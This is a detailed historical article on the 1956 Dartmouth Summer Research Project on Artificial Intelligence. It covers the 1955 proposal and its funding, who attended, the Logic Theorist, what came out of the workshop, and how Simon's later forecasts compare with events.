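# The 1956 Dartmouth Workshop on Artificial Intelligence: Organizers, Participants and Predictions

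## The 1955 proposal: its authors, its claims and its funding

The Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence was a workshop held at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire, from about 18 June to 17 August 1956. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon organized it with a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. The field of artificial intelligence (AI) got its name from the workshop, and many histories of the field start there. Writers on forecasting also cite it, usually as an early case of AI researchers expecting too much too soon.

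In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a two-month study by ten men. They set out a working premise and a list of problems, and each of the four organizers added a plan for his own research.

### The four organizers

McCarthy was an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, and his training had little to do with computers. He earned his doctorate at Princeton in 1951 with a thesis on "Projection Operators and Partial Differential Equations", according to the National Academy of Sciences (2024). In an interview with the computer scientist Nils Nilsson (2007), *Oral History of John McCarthy*, he traced his side interest in machine intelligence to September 1948, when he heard psychologists compare the brain with the computer at the Hixon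 Symposium. Decades later he looked up the proceedings and found no hint of making computers behave intelligently. His first scheme represented a brain and its environment as two interacting finite automata, abstract machines with a fixed number of internal states. The mathematician John von Neumann urged him to write it up, but McCarthy never did because he decided that an automaton's structure could not represent what a brain knows.

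Minsky had been a graduate student in mathematics at Princeton at the same time. By 1955 he was a Junior Fellow at Harvard in mathematics and neurology. He had built a machine that simulated learning by "nerve nets", and his Princeton thesis was titled "Neural Nets and the Brain Model Problem". The proposal used the term "neuron nets" for networks of simplified artificial neurons, the ancestors of today's neural networks.

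Rochester managed information research at IBM in Poughkeepsie, New York. He and another engineer had been jointly responsible for designing the IBM 701, a large computer then in wide use. He had also simulated neuron nets on computers to test theories in neurophysiology. History of Information's *The Design of Machines to Simulate the Behavior of the Human Brain* records that he sat on a panel on that subject at a radio engineers' convention in March 1955. McCarthy met him when IBM was giving MIT a computer to share with other New England colleges and McCarthy was representing Dartmouth. McCarthy then took a summer job in 1955 at Rochester's laboratory, where, he recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he became "converted to AI as a full time activity based on computers".

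Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, was the most eminent of the proposers. He had founded information theory, the mathematics of how much information a message carries and how reliably a noisy channel can transmit it, and had shown how to apply propositional logic to switching circuits. McCarthy and Minsky had both spent the summer of 1952 in his group. Afterwards Shannon and McCarthy began collecting papers by mail for *Automata Studies*, a volume published in 1956 that had some influence on the choice of the new field's name.

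### Cybernetics, automata or artificial intelligence

In the early 1950s, people who wanted to build thinking machines had several names for their work. The best known was cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had defined as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Others spoke of automata theory. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who were writing a program to prove theorems in logic, called their work "complex information processing" and kept using that phrase for some years after 1956.

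McCarthy explained his choice of the term "artificial intelligence" on at least three occasions, all more than thirty years later. In the 1987 recollection he connected it with *Automata Studies*. Shannon had wanted a modest title for the volume and ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence, and McCarthy then found many of the papers pedestrian. So when he had to name the summer study, he "wanted to nail the flag to the mast". In a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1988) wrote that he had also wanted to escape any association with cybernetics, whose concentration on analog feedback he thought misguided, and to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him. He told Nilsson only that he had to call the workshop something, and that he vaguely felt he had heard the phrase before but had never been able to track it down. A history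 column in Communications of the ACM dates the phrase's first appearance to the proposal.

All three reasons may be true, but they are recollections from decades later, and the proposal shows no sign of a quarrel with anyone. The organizers credited work on neuron nets by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, both close to Wiener's circle, and did not mention cybernetics.

They also did not define their new term. A definition that often appears with the proposal describes the goal as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. It comes from a mailing list of interested people that McCarthy compiled after the workshop, which is appended to some copies of the proposal. Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, quotes the definition as part of the proposal but notes that it was missing from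 the copy owned by Ray Solomonoff, a workshop participant.

### What the organizers claimed

The premise of the study, which its authors called a conjecture, is that one can in principle describe learning, in all its aspects, and "any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Four aims follow. The group would look for ways to get machines to use language, to form concepts and abstractions, to solve problems of kinds that only people could then solve, and to improve themselves. McCarthy and colleagues then listed seven aspects of the problem:

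1. Automatic computers. If any machine can do a job, a programmer can make a general-purpose computer simulate that machine.
2. Programming a computer to use a language. A large part of human thought may consist of manipulating words according to rules of reasoning and rules of conjecture. The organizers admitted that nobody had formulated this idea precisely or worked out examples.
3. Neuron nets. How should one arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts? Several groups had partial results, and the problem needed more theory.
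4. The size of a calculation. Where a machine can check whether an answer is valid, it can in principle try every possible answer in order. To say why this is a bad method one needs a measure of efficiency, which in turn requires a theory of how complex different functions are.
5. Self-improvement. A truly intelligent machine would probably work on improving itself. Some schemes for this existed, and the question might also lend itself to abstract study.
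6. Abstractions. The group might classify the kinds of abstraction and describe how a machine could form them from sensory and other data.
7. Randomness and creativity. Perhaps creative thinking differs from competent but unimaginative thinking by an injection of randomness, with intuition to guide it. The organizers called this "fairly attractive and yet clearly incomplete".

The list covers both sides of what later became the field's main division. It has an entry on neuron nets, and its entry on language is an early sketch of symbolic AI, the approach that represents knowledge as symbols and reasons by manipulating them according to rules.

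Readers who quote the proposal as a prediction tend to quote the conjecture, which is the part that predicts least. It is an assumption about what is possible, and it has no date. The argument, completed in the first topic on the list, is that an exact description of a feature of intelligence in effect specifies a machine, and a computer can simulate any machine. Someone could accept all of this and still expect the descriptions to take five hundred years to find. Refuting the conjecture would require showing that some feature of intelligence cannot be described exactly, and a slow decade or two of research would not show that.

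Two sentences later, the organizers forecast that "a significant advance" was possible on "one or more of these problems" if a carefully selected group of scientists worked on it together for a summer. This was a bold hope, since the problems included language and self-improvement. But progress on just one of the four problems would fulfill the forecast, and the proposal does not define how large an advance must be to count as significant. The forecast also depended on the group staying together for the whole summer. McCarthy had borrowed this model from the defense world. He had heard of a summer study by the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, that people judged a success, and he supposed that several people working full time on AI might do as well. (He told Nilsson in 2007 that this had been "very much over optimistic".) The proposal gives no date for human-level AI, meaning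 a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.

Under the proposal's first topic, the organizers conceded that the speed and memory of existing computers might be insufficient to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. They nevertheless thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". This view helps to explain their confident forecast. If the shortage was of ideas about programming, a summer of hard thinking by the right people could relieve it without better hardware. The remark gives no timeline, but it is perhaps the statement in the proposal most relevant to how long AI would take.

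### The individual research statements

"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" ran to 17 typescript pages plus a title page, and only about the first five pages set out the joint proposal. When *AI Magazine* reprinted it in 2006, it left out the four men's individual research plans to save space, which may be one reason people seldom quote them. The full version reads as more cautious than its opening paragraph suggests.

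Shannon warned that he might not be able to attend for the whole two months. He offered two topics. The first was to apply information theory to computing machines and brain models. Engineers knew something about sending messages reliably through a noisy channel, and he wanted to know how much redundancy a machine needs to compute reliably with unreliable parts. The second was to construct a series of theoretical environments, each with a brain model that could adapt to it. He observed that people who discussed mechanized intelligence usually had in mind the most advanced human activities, such as proving theorems, writing music or playing chess. He proposed to start with an environment that was simple and merely indifferent to the machine, and to work up towards those activities in easy stages.

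Minsky started from a machine that learns by trial and error and can be trained to seek goals if it has inputs, outputs and a criterion of success. He argued that it would get through a complicated environment only by "painfully slow steps" unless it could also abstract from what it senses. It would need motor abstractions too, which relate its actions to the changes they cause. Minsky proposed pairing the two kinds so that the machine could work out what it would sense if it acted in a given way. Over time it would build an abstract model of its surroundings and could try out solutions in the model before trying them in the world. He thought an observer would then have to regard its behavior as rather imaginative. He hoped to have a model of such a machine "fairly close to the stage of programming" by the summer of 1956.

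That sentence is the closest thing in the proposal to a personal forecast with a date, and the forecast is for a design almost ready to be turned into code. Hertog, in *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*, misattributes it to McCarthy and offers it as evidence that McCarthy was "bullish" about a thinking machine.

Rochester wrote the most, about how to make a machine show originality, a problem he had worked on sporadically for about five years. He adopted the psychologist Kenneth Craik's idea that thinking consists of building small engines in the brain that simulate the environment and so predict the results of actions. On this view, when every reasonable attempt at a problem has failed, the engine must be slightly wrong, and the thinker has to try modifications until one works. There are far too many possible modifications to try at random. To illustrate this, Rochester described a program that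 generates a random number once every 10,000 steps and executes it as an instruction. It would behave chaotically until the machine reached a forbidden operation or a stop instruction. The randomness therefore needs guidance, which he thought could be found either by discovering how the brain guides it and copying that method, or by choosing a class of real problems that require originality and trying to write a program that solves them.

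Rochester thought that either approach "would probably eventually succeed", but he could not say which would succeed first or "how many years or generations" the work would need. He had mostly followed the first, and he reported that his simulations of neuron nets had not yet yielded a way to solve problems requiring originality, because too many links between the activity of neurons and problem solving were unknown. He declined to predict what stage he would have reached by the following summer. In the same typescript, he put his name to the joint forecast of a significant advance in one summer. That forecast is compatible with his view that one of the central problems might not be solved in his lifetime, since an advance can be significant and still leave generations of work. Rochester at least appears to have understood the forecast that way.

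McCarthy proposed to study the relation of language to intelligence. Like Minsky, he thought that trial and error would never produce very complicated behavior if applied directly to sensations and movements, and that it had to work at a higher level of abstraction. Instead of Minsky's internal model, he proposed to use language, which the human mind apparently uses to handle complicated matters. English had properties that every formal language so far lacked. Arguments in English can be concise, and its users can set up any other language within it and refer to themselves and to their own progress on a problem. If completely formulated, English would include rules for making conjectures as well as rules of proof. McCarthy wanted to construct an artificial language with these properties, in which short English statements would have short counterparts, and to include in it notions such as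 physical object and event. He hoped that such a language would make it possible to program a machine to learn to play games well and do other tasks, but he gave no date for this. The plan addressed the objection that had made him drop his brain automaton, since the language was meant to let a machine state what it knows.

### The grant

McCarthy first approached the Rockefeller Foundation in February 1955, the month he arrived at Dartmouth. He later believed that Shannon had suggested the Foundation. According to Solomonoff, who drew on the Foundation's file, McCarthy and Shannon met Robert Morison, the Foundation's director of biological and medical research, in June to discuss what kind of proposal might succeed. Morison was very unsure that there would be money for anything so visionary. The organizers still sent him the finished proposal on 2 September.

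They asked for $13,500. The largest item was $7,200 for six salaries of $1,200 at faculty level, and there was $1,400 for two graduate students. They expected Bell Laboratories and IBM to go on paying their own men, which presumably accounts for the other two of the ten. Travel, rent, secretarial and organizational costs and a reserve made up the remainder. (The items in the Stanford University transcription add up to only $13,000, so somebody lost $500, either in 1955 or in the copying.)

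The Foundation had already supported Wiener's work on cybernetics in the 1940s, and Warren Weaver, its director of natural sciences, had written a book on information theory with Shannon. But according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Weaver was restrained in his support and left the decision to Morison. On 30 November 1955, Morison wrote to McCarthy offering $7,500 for five weeks. He hoped McCarthy would not think the Foundation overcautious, and explained that people there generally felt that "this new field of mathematical models for thought", though challenging for the long run, was "still difficult to grasp very clearly". They therefore preferred "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach" to a very substantial grant.

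The cut mainly shortened the period funded, since both the request and the offer work out at roughly $1,500 a week. Morison's letter also shows that at least one well-placed reader at the time saw the proposal as a speculative venture in a young science, of long-term interest. He gave no sign of expecting results by September.

McCarthy's recollections of the proposal and its funding were less exact than the archive. In 1987 he wrote that the organizers had asked for $15,000, and that he believed Oliver Selfridge of MIT had also signed the proposal, which bears only four names. He had warned readers that he was writing without looking at documents and that the subject required a historian. He also gave different accounts of how the grant affected the workshop. In an interview that Solomonoff quotes, he complained that the Foundation had not given "anywhere near enough money" to keep the whole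 group together for the whole summer. In 1987 he had doubted that the group even spent all of the $7,500, and blamed the timing of the grant. The money came through in December, which he thought remarkably fast for a foundation, but by then most of the people he wanted had already made firm plans for the summer.

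## The summer of 1956: who came and what they did

On 26 May 1956, McCarthy sent Morison the names of eleven people and the time he expected each to spend at Dartmouth, as Grace Solomonoff found in the Foundation's file:

- For the full period: Minsky, Julian Bigelow, Donald MacKay, Ray Solomonoff, John Holland and McCarthy himself.
- For four weeks: Shannon, Rochester and Oliver Selfridge.
- For the first two weeks: Allen Newell and Herbert Simon.

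McCarthy told Morison that the group would concentrate on programming a calculator "to form concepts and to form generalizations", though this might change once they met.

### Who came

Ray Solomonoff, a University of Chicago graduate who worked for a small research company in New York, was invited partly because of his note-taking. Minsky had told the other organizers that Solomonoff constantly wrote down everyone's ideas, which would make a report on the project easy to write. The workshop never produced a report, but Solomonoff's notes are now the main source for what happened there. According to him, it lasted about eight weeks, though many histories give six.

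Solomonoff's list of those who came has twenty entries: himself, Minsky, McCarthy, Shannon, Trenchard More, Rochester, Selfridge, Bigelow, W. Ross Ashby, Warren McCulloch, Abraham Robinson, Tom Etter, John Nash, David Sayre, Arthur Samuel, Kenneth Shoulders, a friend of Shoulders, Alex Bernstein, Simon and Newell. It includes nine of the eleven people McCarthy had listed, all but MacKay and Holland, who did not come. Rochester attended, but he was busy with a new IBM computer, the 704, so his student More stood in for him for three weeks.

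Of the six people McCarthy expected for the full period, only he, Minsky and Solomonoff stayed throughout, apart from an absence by Minsky in July. *Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Report on the 5th and 6th Week* (More, 1956) covers the two weeks in which More took attendance. Only Etter, McCarthy, More and Solomonoff attended from 16 to 20 July, and Minsky returned the following Monday. The largest session of the two weeks had seven people, and daily attendance over the summer ranged from three to about eight.

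Published lists of participants differ because nobody kept an official one. McCarthy lost his list. More later wrote down 32 names, ordered by a mixture of attendance, interest, centrality and "suggested attendance", so his list includes Norbert Wiener, MacKay and Holland. A third list is McCarthy's 47-name mailing list, *People Interested in the Artificial Intelligence Problem* (1956), which he sent out so that people who wanted to exchange papers could find each other. It includes sixteen of the twenty people on Solomonoff's list but omits Samuel, who certainly came. Solomonoff's list probably has gaps too. He did not mention Bernard Widrow, then at MIT, who recalled driving up with a friend and staying for a week.

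For most of the visitors, little more than a few dates and a topic survives.

| Participant | Affiliation | Stay | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | Dartmouth | Whole summer | Chess; well-defined problems |
| Minsky | Harvard | Most of the summer | A geometry machine |
| Ray Solomonoff | Technical Research Group | Whole summer | Inductive inference |
| More | MIT | Three weeks | Programs for deductive proof |
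| Rochester | IBM | Four weeks planned; there in August | Problems in probability |
| Shannon | Bell Laboratories | Four weeks planned; there in July and August | Comments on others' work |
| Selfridge | MIT | Four weeks planned; there in August | Learning |
| Bigelow | Institute for Advanced Study | Full period planned; there in August | Dangers of vague talk |
| Newell and Simon | Carnegie Institute of Technology | Two weeks planned | Logic Theorist |
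| Ashby | Barnwood House, Gloucester | 23 and 24 July | The homeostat |
| McCulloch | MIT | Short visits in July | The brain as a Turing machine |
| Samuel | IBM | 6 and 7 August | Checkers |
| Bernstein | IBM | 8 August | Chess |

### The sessions

The group had the top floor of the mathematics department to itself. On most weekdays someone led a discussion of his own project in the main classroom.

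Ashby, who wrote *Design for a Brain*, described his homeostat, an electromechanical device with four connected units, each with a magnetic needle. The needles stayed near the center as long as the system was stable. If a needle swung far enough to hit a stop, the machine switched some of its own connections, and it kept doing this until it found a stable arrangement. More and Solomonoff took notes, and between them they recorded two faults. The homeostat had no memory, so after learning to handle A and then B, it needed as long as before to handle A again. The time it took also grew exponentially with the number of units. Ashby was fascinated by the thought that a table of random numbers contains everything one could want, so that selection is the only problem. McCarthy similarly thought that the real problem was how to speed up search.

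Samuel already had a program that played checkers, though according to Solomonoff his interest was in learning rather than the game. The program spent about half its time evaluating positions and half updating them. It played well even when its evaluations were "seriously wrong". Bernstein wanted to turn a chess player's intuitions into explicit rules, and suggested that a program could learn by adjusting its weights until it would have chosen the winner's moves. Minsky's proposed geometry machine would prove theorems by drawing a diagram and using it to guess which intermediate results were worth proving. He hoped eventually to generalize about such devices to find methods for inventing new ones.

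Solomonoff spoke on 10 July and again on the last day, 17 August. *An Inductive Inference Machine* (Solomonoff, 1956) describes a machine that would learn from worked examples. It would look for patterns in arrays of symbols, use them to predict further arrays, and track how well each pattern predicted. At the first talk Shannon suggested simulating the machine by hand, and McCarthy worried about the length of some searches. Minsky was happy to add special-purpose mechanisms wherever they helped, which Solomonoff strongly disliked.

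That exchange reflected a wider disagreement. Solomonoff wanted to work lightly on many problems that people can solve and find out what they have in common, while most of the others preferred to study one well-defined domain in depth. He also wanted the machine to reason with probabilities, so that a single bad example would not mislead it permanently. McCarthy thought that probabilistic methods would make the search too large. Selfridge at least agreed with Solomonoff that learning needs some statistics.

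On 7 August McCarthy suggested chess as the joint project that the proposal had promised, but no joint project followed. Solomonoff noted the responses. Shannon was interested in chess but not convinced that it had much to do with artificial intelligence. Selfridge didn't think chess was so great and Rochester preferred exercises from a textbook on probability, but both would go along with chess if there was nothing better. Samuel thought checkers would do as well. Minsky was "very much against chess" and wanted more interest in his geometry machine. Bigelow would tolerate chess or any other approach, but was "not so optimistic" about how good thinking machines could be in a few years.

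### The Logic Theorist

Newell and Simon brought a program that was further along than almost anything else at the workshop, but less far along than many later accounts suggest. They had written it with Cliff Shaw of RAND. They had started with chess, turned to geometry in October 1955, and soon switched to symbolic logic, which did not require them to simulate diagrams and vision. Their test material was *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived the theorems of logic from a few axioms.

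*Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) reconstructs the history of the Logic Theorist. In early summer 1956, the program was a complete set of instructions for an abstract machine that did not exist. Newell and Simon had tested it by hand, with Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students acting as the components. It produced its first proof on a real computer, RAND's JOHNNIAC, in August. McCarthy later recalled that only Samuel and the team of Newell, Simon and Shaw had results from computer programs. But if Newell and Simon attended during the first two weeks, as planned, their results at that point still came from the hand test.

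One way to make a computer prove theorems is to start from the axioms and derive everything that follows in one step, then everything that follows in two, until the desired theorem turns up. This is the exhaustive method that the organizers had called a bad one in the proposal. If ten moves are possible at every step, there are 100,000 sequences of five moves and ten billion sequences of ten. The Logic Theorist instead starts from the theorem to be proved and works backwards, considering only axioms and earlier theorems whose form fits. It has three methods:

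1. Substitution. The program looks for an axiom or earlier theorem that turns into the target when one replaces its variables with other expressions. If there is one, the proof is finished.
2. Detachment. To prove B, the program looks for a known theorem of the form "A implies B". It then only has to prove A, which becomes a subproblem.
3. Chaining. To prove "A implies C", it looks for a known theorem "A implies B" and takes "B implies C" as the subproblem. It can also start from the other end, with a known "B implies C", and try to prove "A implies B".

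The program also treats "p implies q" and "not-p or q" as interchangeable, because *Principia* defines the first as the second. It tries substitution on each new subproblem and, if that fails, derives further subproblems. It stops when it finds a proof, runs out of subproblems or reaches a limit on effort.

Theorem 2.08 of *Principia*, "p implies p", is short enough to follow by hand. Substitution fails, since no axiom or earlier theorem has this form. Detachment can use theorem 2.02, "q implies (p implies q)". With p in place of q this becomes "p implies (p implies p)", so it would be enough to prove p. But p can be any statement, true or false, and the attempt is a dead end. Chaining works. Theorem 2.07 is "p implies (p or p)", which begins in the right way and leaves the subproblem "(p or p) implies p". That is axiom 1.2. In forward order the proof is:

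p → (p ∨ p)  (theorem 2.07)
(p ∨ p) → p  (axiom 1.2)
therefore p → p

Methods of this kind are heuristics, rules of thumb that greatly reduce the search but do not guarantee success. One afternoon the participants looked up the word in the department's dictionary. Because the program relies on heuristics, it misses some theorems that an exhaustive search would eventually prove. Its designers explained, for example, that it could never prove theorem 2.13, "p or not-not-not-p".

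In *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), Newell, Shaw and Simon reported that the JOHNNIAC version had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. The program also proved theorem 2.85, which comes after those 52, and its proof was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's. Russell "responded with delight" when Simon showed him the proof.

The program that Newell and Simon published in 1956 had apparently never run on a computer until Moews repaired it for the 2026 reconstruction. He supplied several operations that they had used but not defined, and fixed a routine that could loop forever by replacing a variable with an expression containing the same variable. The repaired program proved 40 of the 52 theorems. A teaching version from 1963 proved 33, plus two by doubtful means, including the impossible theorem 2.13, which it reached through an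 invalid form of chaining.

The counts of 40 and 38 come from different versions with different limits on effort, so the older program was not necessarily better. Still, the rerun confirms that the published design works roughly as well as its successor reportedly did. In May 1956 Newell and Simon wrote that, judging by their hand simulations, the program would prove the theorems of the chapter. In the rerun, it failed on twelve of the first 52 within the limit that Moews used. Moews and Shrager were most struck that the 1956 program could not print a proof, although it could find the steps and detect when it had succeeded.

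### What the participants thought of it

In a sour summary that August, Solomonoff wrote that the project "wasn't very suggestive" and that he had "got idea of how poor most thought in this field is". He had, however, finished and duplicated his own report, which he marked as very important, and met some interesting people. Among the few ideas he took away was that his colleagues might eventually invent a thinking machine "simply by working more and more interesting special problems". He was more generous at the anniversary conference fifty years later. The Dartmouth's *AI conference returns to college after 50 yrs* (2006) quotes him as saying of the early programs, "It felt like it was magic". The 1956 note is better evidence of what he thought at the time, and it does not mention the Logic Theorist.

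McCarthy was nearly as blunt in 1987, when he wrote, "There was no real joint work." People who were already working on AI mostly kept to their own approaches, and those who mainly worked on something else did not take up AI. More's account was warmer. He described each member's interests in detail and felt that many of them had influenced him. He later developed a mathematical theory of arrays. Samuel remembered the summer as "very interesting, very stimulating, very exciting".

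These verdicts can be reconciled. McCarthy was judging the workshop as a joint effort to solve a problem, which it was not, while More and Samuel were praising its conversation. Morison, who had funded it as a modest gamble, seems to have been satisfied. When McCarthy sent him Solomonoff's paper in November 1956, Morison replied that the Foundation was pleased to see some of the ideas worked out so fully.

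The proposal's standard was a significant advance on at least one of its problems. The Logic Theorist is the strongest candidate for such an advance, but Newell, Simon and Shaw had designed it before the workshop and got it running on a computer in California, so it owed little to a group of scientists spending the summer together.

### What came out of it

Four later pieces of work have a documented connection with the summer.

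Rochester became enthusiastic about Minsky's geometry machine and described it to Herbert Gelernter, a new physics PhD who joined IBM in September 1956 and had not been at Dartmouth. Gelernter had a working geometry prover by 1959. McCarthy considered it the best AI work IBM had done up to 1987.

McCarthy took the idea of list processing from Newell, Simon and Shaw. In list processing, a program stores its data as chains of linked cells that it can extend and rearrange while it runs. He wanted to combine this with the style of Fortran, IBM's language for numerical work, and as a consultant he persuaded Gelernter's team to build a list-processing language on top of Fortran. Fortran no longer seemed adequate to him after he invented conditional expressions and saw how to use them in functions that call themselves. In the fall of 1958 he started work on a new language, Lisp, which AI researchers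 used for decades.

Minsky moved from neuron nets to symbolic AI, and he gave Solomonoff most of the credit. In a tribute after Solomonoff's death in 2009, he wrote that Solomonoff's scheme for inductive inference had "completely replaced my older approach". He had given the historian Pamela McCorduck a different account, saying that he received the Logic Theorist casually because he had already sketched a search procedure for the geometry machine and simulated it by hand in about an hour. The dates do not show which account is right. Minsky was writing about a logic-proving machine on 6 July, four days before Solomonoff's first talk, but the two men were old friends and Solomonoff had been circulating his ideas since the winter. Solomonoff probably did influence him, though one would expect Minsky to be generous about it in a memorial tribute.

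Solomonoff's theory of prediction grew out of a conversation with McCarthy, although McCarthy distrusted probabilistic methods. McCarthy had argued in a talk that every well-defined mathematical problem amounts to finding, for a given machine M and output s, an input p such that M(p) = s. Solomonoff asked how this applied to predicting the next symbol in a long sequence of observations. The next day McCarthy asked him to suppose that he opened a door in an old house and found a computer printing out exactly his sequence. When it was about to print the next symbol, wouldn't he bet that it would be right? This account is Solomonoff's, from 1997, but he had written in a note of 23 July 1956 that the idea "may, indeed, work". In his 1964 papers he developed it into algorithmic probability, one of the foundations of algorithmic information theory. The method considers all the programs that would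 print the observed sequence and weights each by 2⁻ⁿ, where n is its length in binary digits, so shorter programs count for more. The prediction is the weighted vote of these programs on the next symbol.

### Did the workshop found the field?

Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* describes the workshop as "the birth of this field of research", which is hard to defend as a claim about ideas or programs. Researchers had compared brains and computers at the Macy conferences on cybernetics from the 1940s on, at the Hixon Symposium in 1948 and at a conference in Paris in 1951. McCarthy, in *The Dartmouth Workshop*, called the Hixon comparison "rather theoretical", because nobody had completed a stored-program computer before 1949. That objection does not apply to the work of 1954 and 1955, and McCarthy himself dated the first continuous work on AI to Newell and Simon in 1954. In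 January 1956 Simon told his class that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas.

The historian Ronald Kline examined the workshop's tangled relations with cybernetics and automata studies in a 2011 article based on unpublished archives. Grace Solomonoff quotes the article's phrase "a piece of AI mythology" and draws on it for the common view that the workshop's main result was the debut of symbolic AI, which displaced the modeling of brains. That shift did happen, but it was hardly visible that summer. Ashby and McCulloch, two of the best-known cyberneticians, came and spoke. McCarthy had hoped to present several of the group's papers at a symposium on information theory in September but missed a deadline, so the proceedings included only two, one on the Logic Theorist and one by Rochester and colleagues on simulated neuron nets.

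The participants also did not agree on a theory. Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, argues that what launched the field was the shared vision that computers can perform intelligent tasks. Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, credits the meeting with setting AI apart from neighboring efforts and defining its main areas. Her claim that it set AI apart is the stronger one, since the main areas were already in the proposal and the participants could not agree on which to pursue.

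McCarthy thought the workshop's direct scientific result was meager, though "perhaps no more meager than that of many conferences", but believed the workshop mattered because it had named the subject and drawn engineers' attention to it. His evidence was a meeting in the spring of 1958, when he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner of MIT that they wanted to start an artificial intelligence laboratory. Wiesner was enthusiastic, and McCarthy thought that without the workshop they would have met with a blank stare.

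## What the participants predicted from 1957 on, and what happened

The dated forecasts that people now associate with Dartmouth come from individual participants, who made them after the workshop, and not from the proposal. The best known are in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the text of a speech that Simon gave to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Newell contributed to the content.

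### Simon's four predictions

Operations research, which applies mathematics to management, had done well with problems that can be stated in numbers and solved by a known computation. Simon told his audience that most executive decisions are not like this. Drafting a sick-leave policy means searching for words, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. He argued that heuristic programs would soon be able to tackle such problems, though he warned that successful examples were "still very few". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints his list of examples. Besides the Logic Theorist, the list includes a program by Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, a computer that designed small electric motors, a program that played checkers fairly well, and the ILLIAC at the University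 of Illinois, which composed counterpoint.

On this basis Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or qualitative statements about what such programs are like. (Conversable Economist's version of this last prediction ends at "qualitative statements", which makes it almost trivially true.) Simon added that machines "that think, that learn, and that create" already existed. He also forecast human-level AI, but without a date, saying that in "a visible future" these machines would handle every kind of problem to which people had applied their minds.

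| Claim | Deadline | What happened | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | November 1967 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | About 30 years |
| Important new theorem | November 1967 | Reasoning software solved the Robbins problem in 1996 | About 29 years, if that theorem is important enough |
| Music of considerable aesthetic value | November 1967 | Probably true by now, but no event settled it | Unclear |
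| Most psychological theories as programs | November 1967 | The view of thinking as computation spread from the late 1970s | At least a decade, on a loose reading |

The chess result is the clearest. Sullivan (1997) pointed out in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* that IBM's Deep Blue and Kasparov did not play for an official title, but most people regarded Kasparov as the best human player. Simon's proviso about the rules arguably accounts for the lack of an official title.

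When Simon's prediction about mathematics came true depends on how strictly one reads "discover" and "important". The 1976 proof of the four-color theorem needed a computer, but people devised the proof and used the machine to check the cases. Sullivan's best candidate was the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had puzzled mathematicians for more than sixty years until reasoning software at Argonne National Laboratory solved it in 1996. He noted that the program had not discovered the theorem, because Herbert Robbins had posed the question in the 1930s. Simon probably used the word less strictly, since in the same speech he praised the Logic Theorist for discovering proofs, though its theorems all came from a book. By his usage, the Robbins proof is the earliest event that fits the prediction, unless it is considered too specialized to be important, in which case only a later result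 could fit.

The music prediction depends on which critics one asks, and Sullivan could not think of a match for it in 1997.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, attribute the delay in psychology largely to the computers. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies had one, and a co-founder of the Center, George Miller, favored the new approach. In an average week of 1965–66 the computer was in use for 83 hours, but 56 of those went to debugging and maintenance. As late as 1969 the Center was running no simulations of thinking. The approach became widely accepted after personal computers reached psychology laboratories in the late 1970s, and Simon agreed with this explanation. But the idea psychologists accepted, that thinking is a kind of computation, is weaker than what he had predicted.

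Critics objected to Simon's predictions before the ten-year deadline. Richard Bellman, the mathematician who introduced dynamic programming, opened his *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* with a mock rule for aspiring prophets: "Never make negative predictions." He thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without defining the terms. Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to people. Forty years later, in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an email exchange about the speech, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again in the equivalent position. They failed as ten-year forecasts, so his verdict makes sense only if they are judged on direction rather than timing.

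### Simon in 1960 and Minsky in the 1960s

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be technically capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, thinks this sentence sounds more extreme out of context. Simon went on to list the jobs in which people would keep the greatest advantage. They included work that requires dealing flexibly with rough surroundings, such as some manual labor and driving earth-moving equipment, as well as some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service.

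The context changes Simon's claim less than Muehlhauser suggests. Simon was applying comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do what it is relatively best at, even if one party is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary, for example, still gains by leaving him the typing. People could therefore keep these jobs in Simon's 1980 even if machines could do them. The passage does show that he expected a mild change in employment, with people "somewhat less involved" in an organization's daily work and somewhat more in maintaining the system. But it doesn't qualify his claim about what machines would be able to do, which was wrong. In 1980, machines still couldn't do a great deal of ordinary mental and manual work, and much manual work is still beyond them in 2026. His list of human strengths has proved more accurate than his widely quoted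 sentence about machines.

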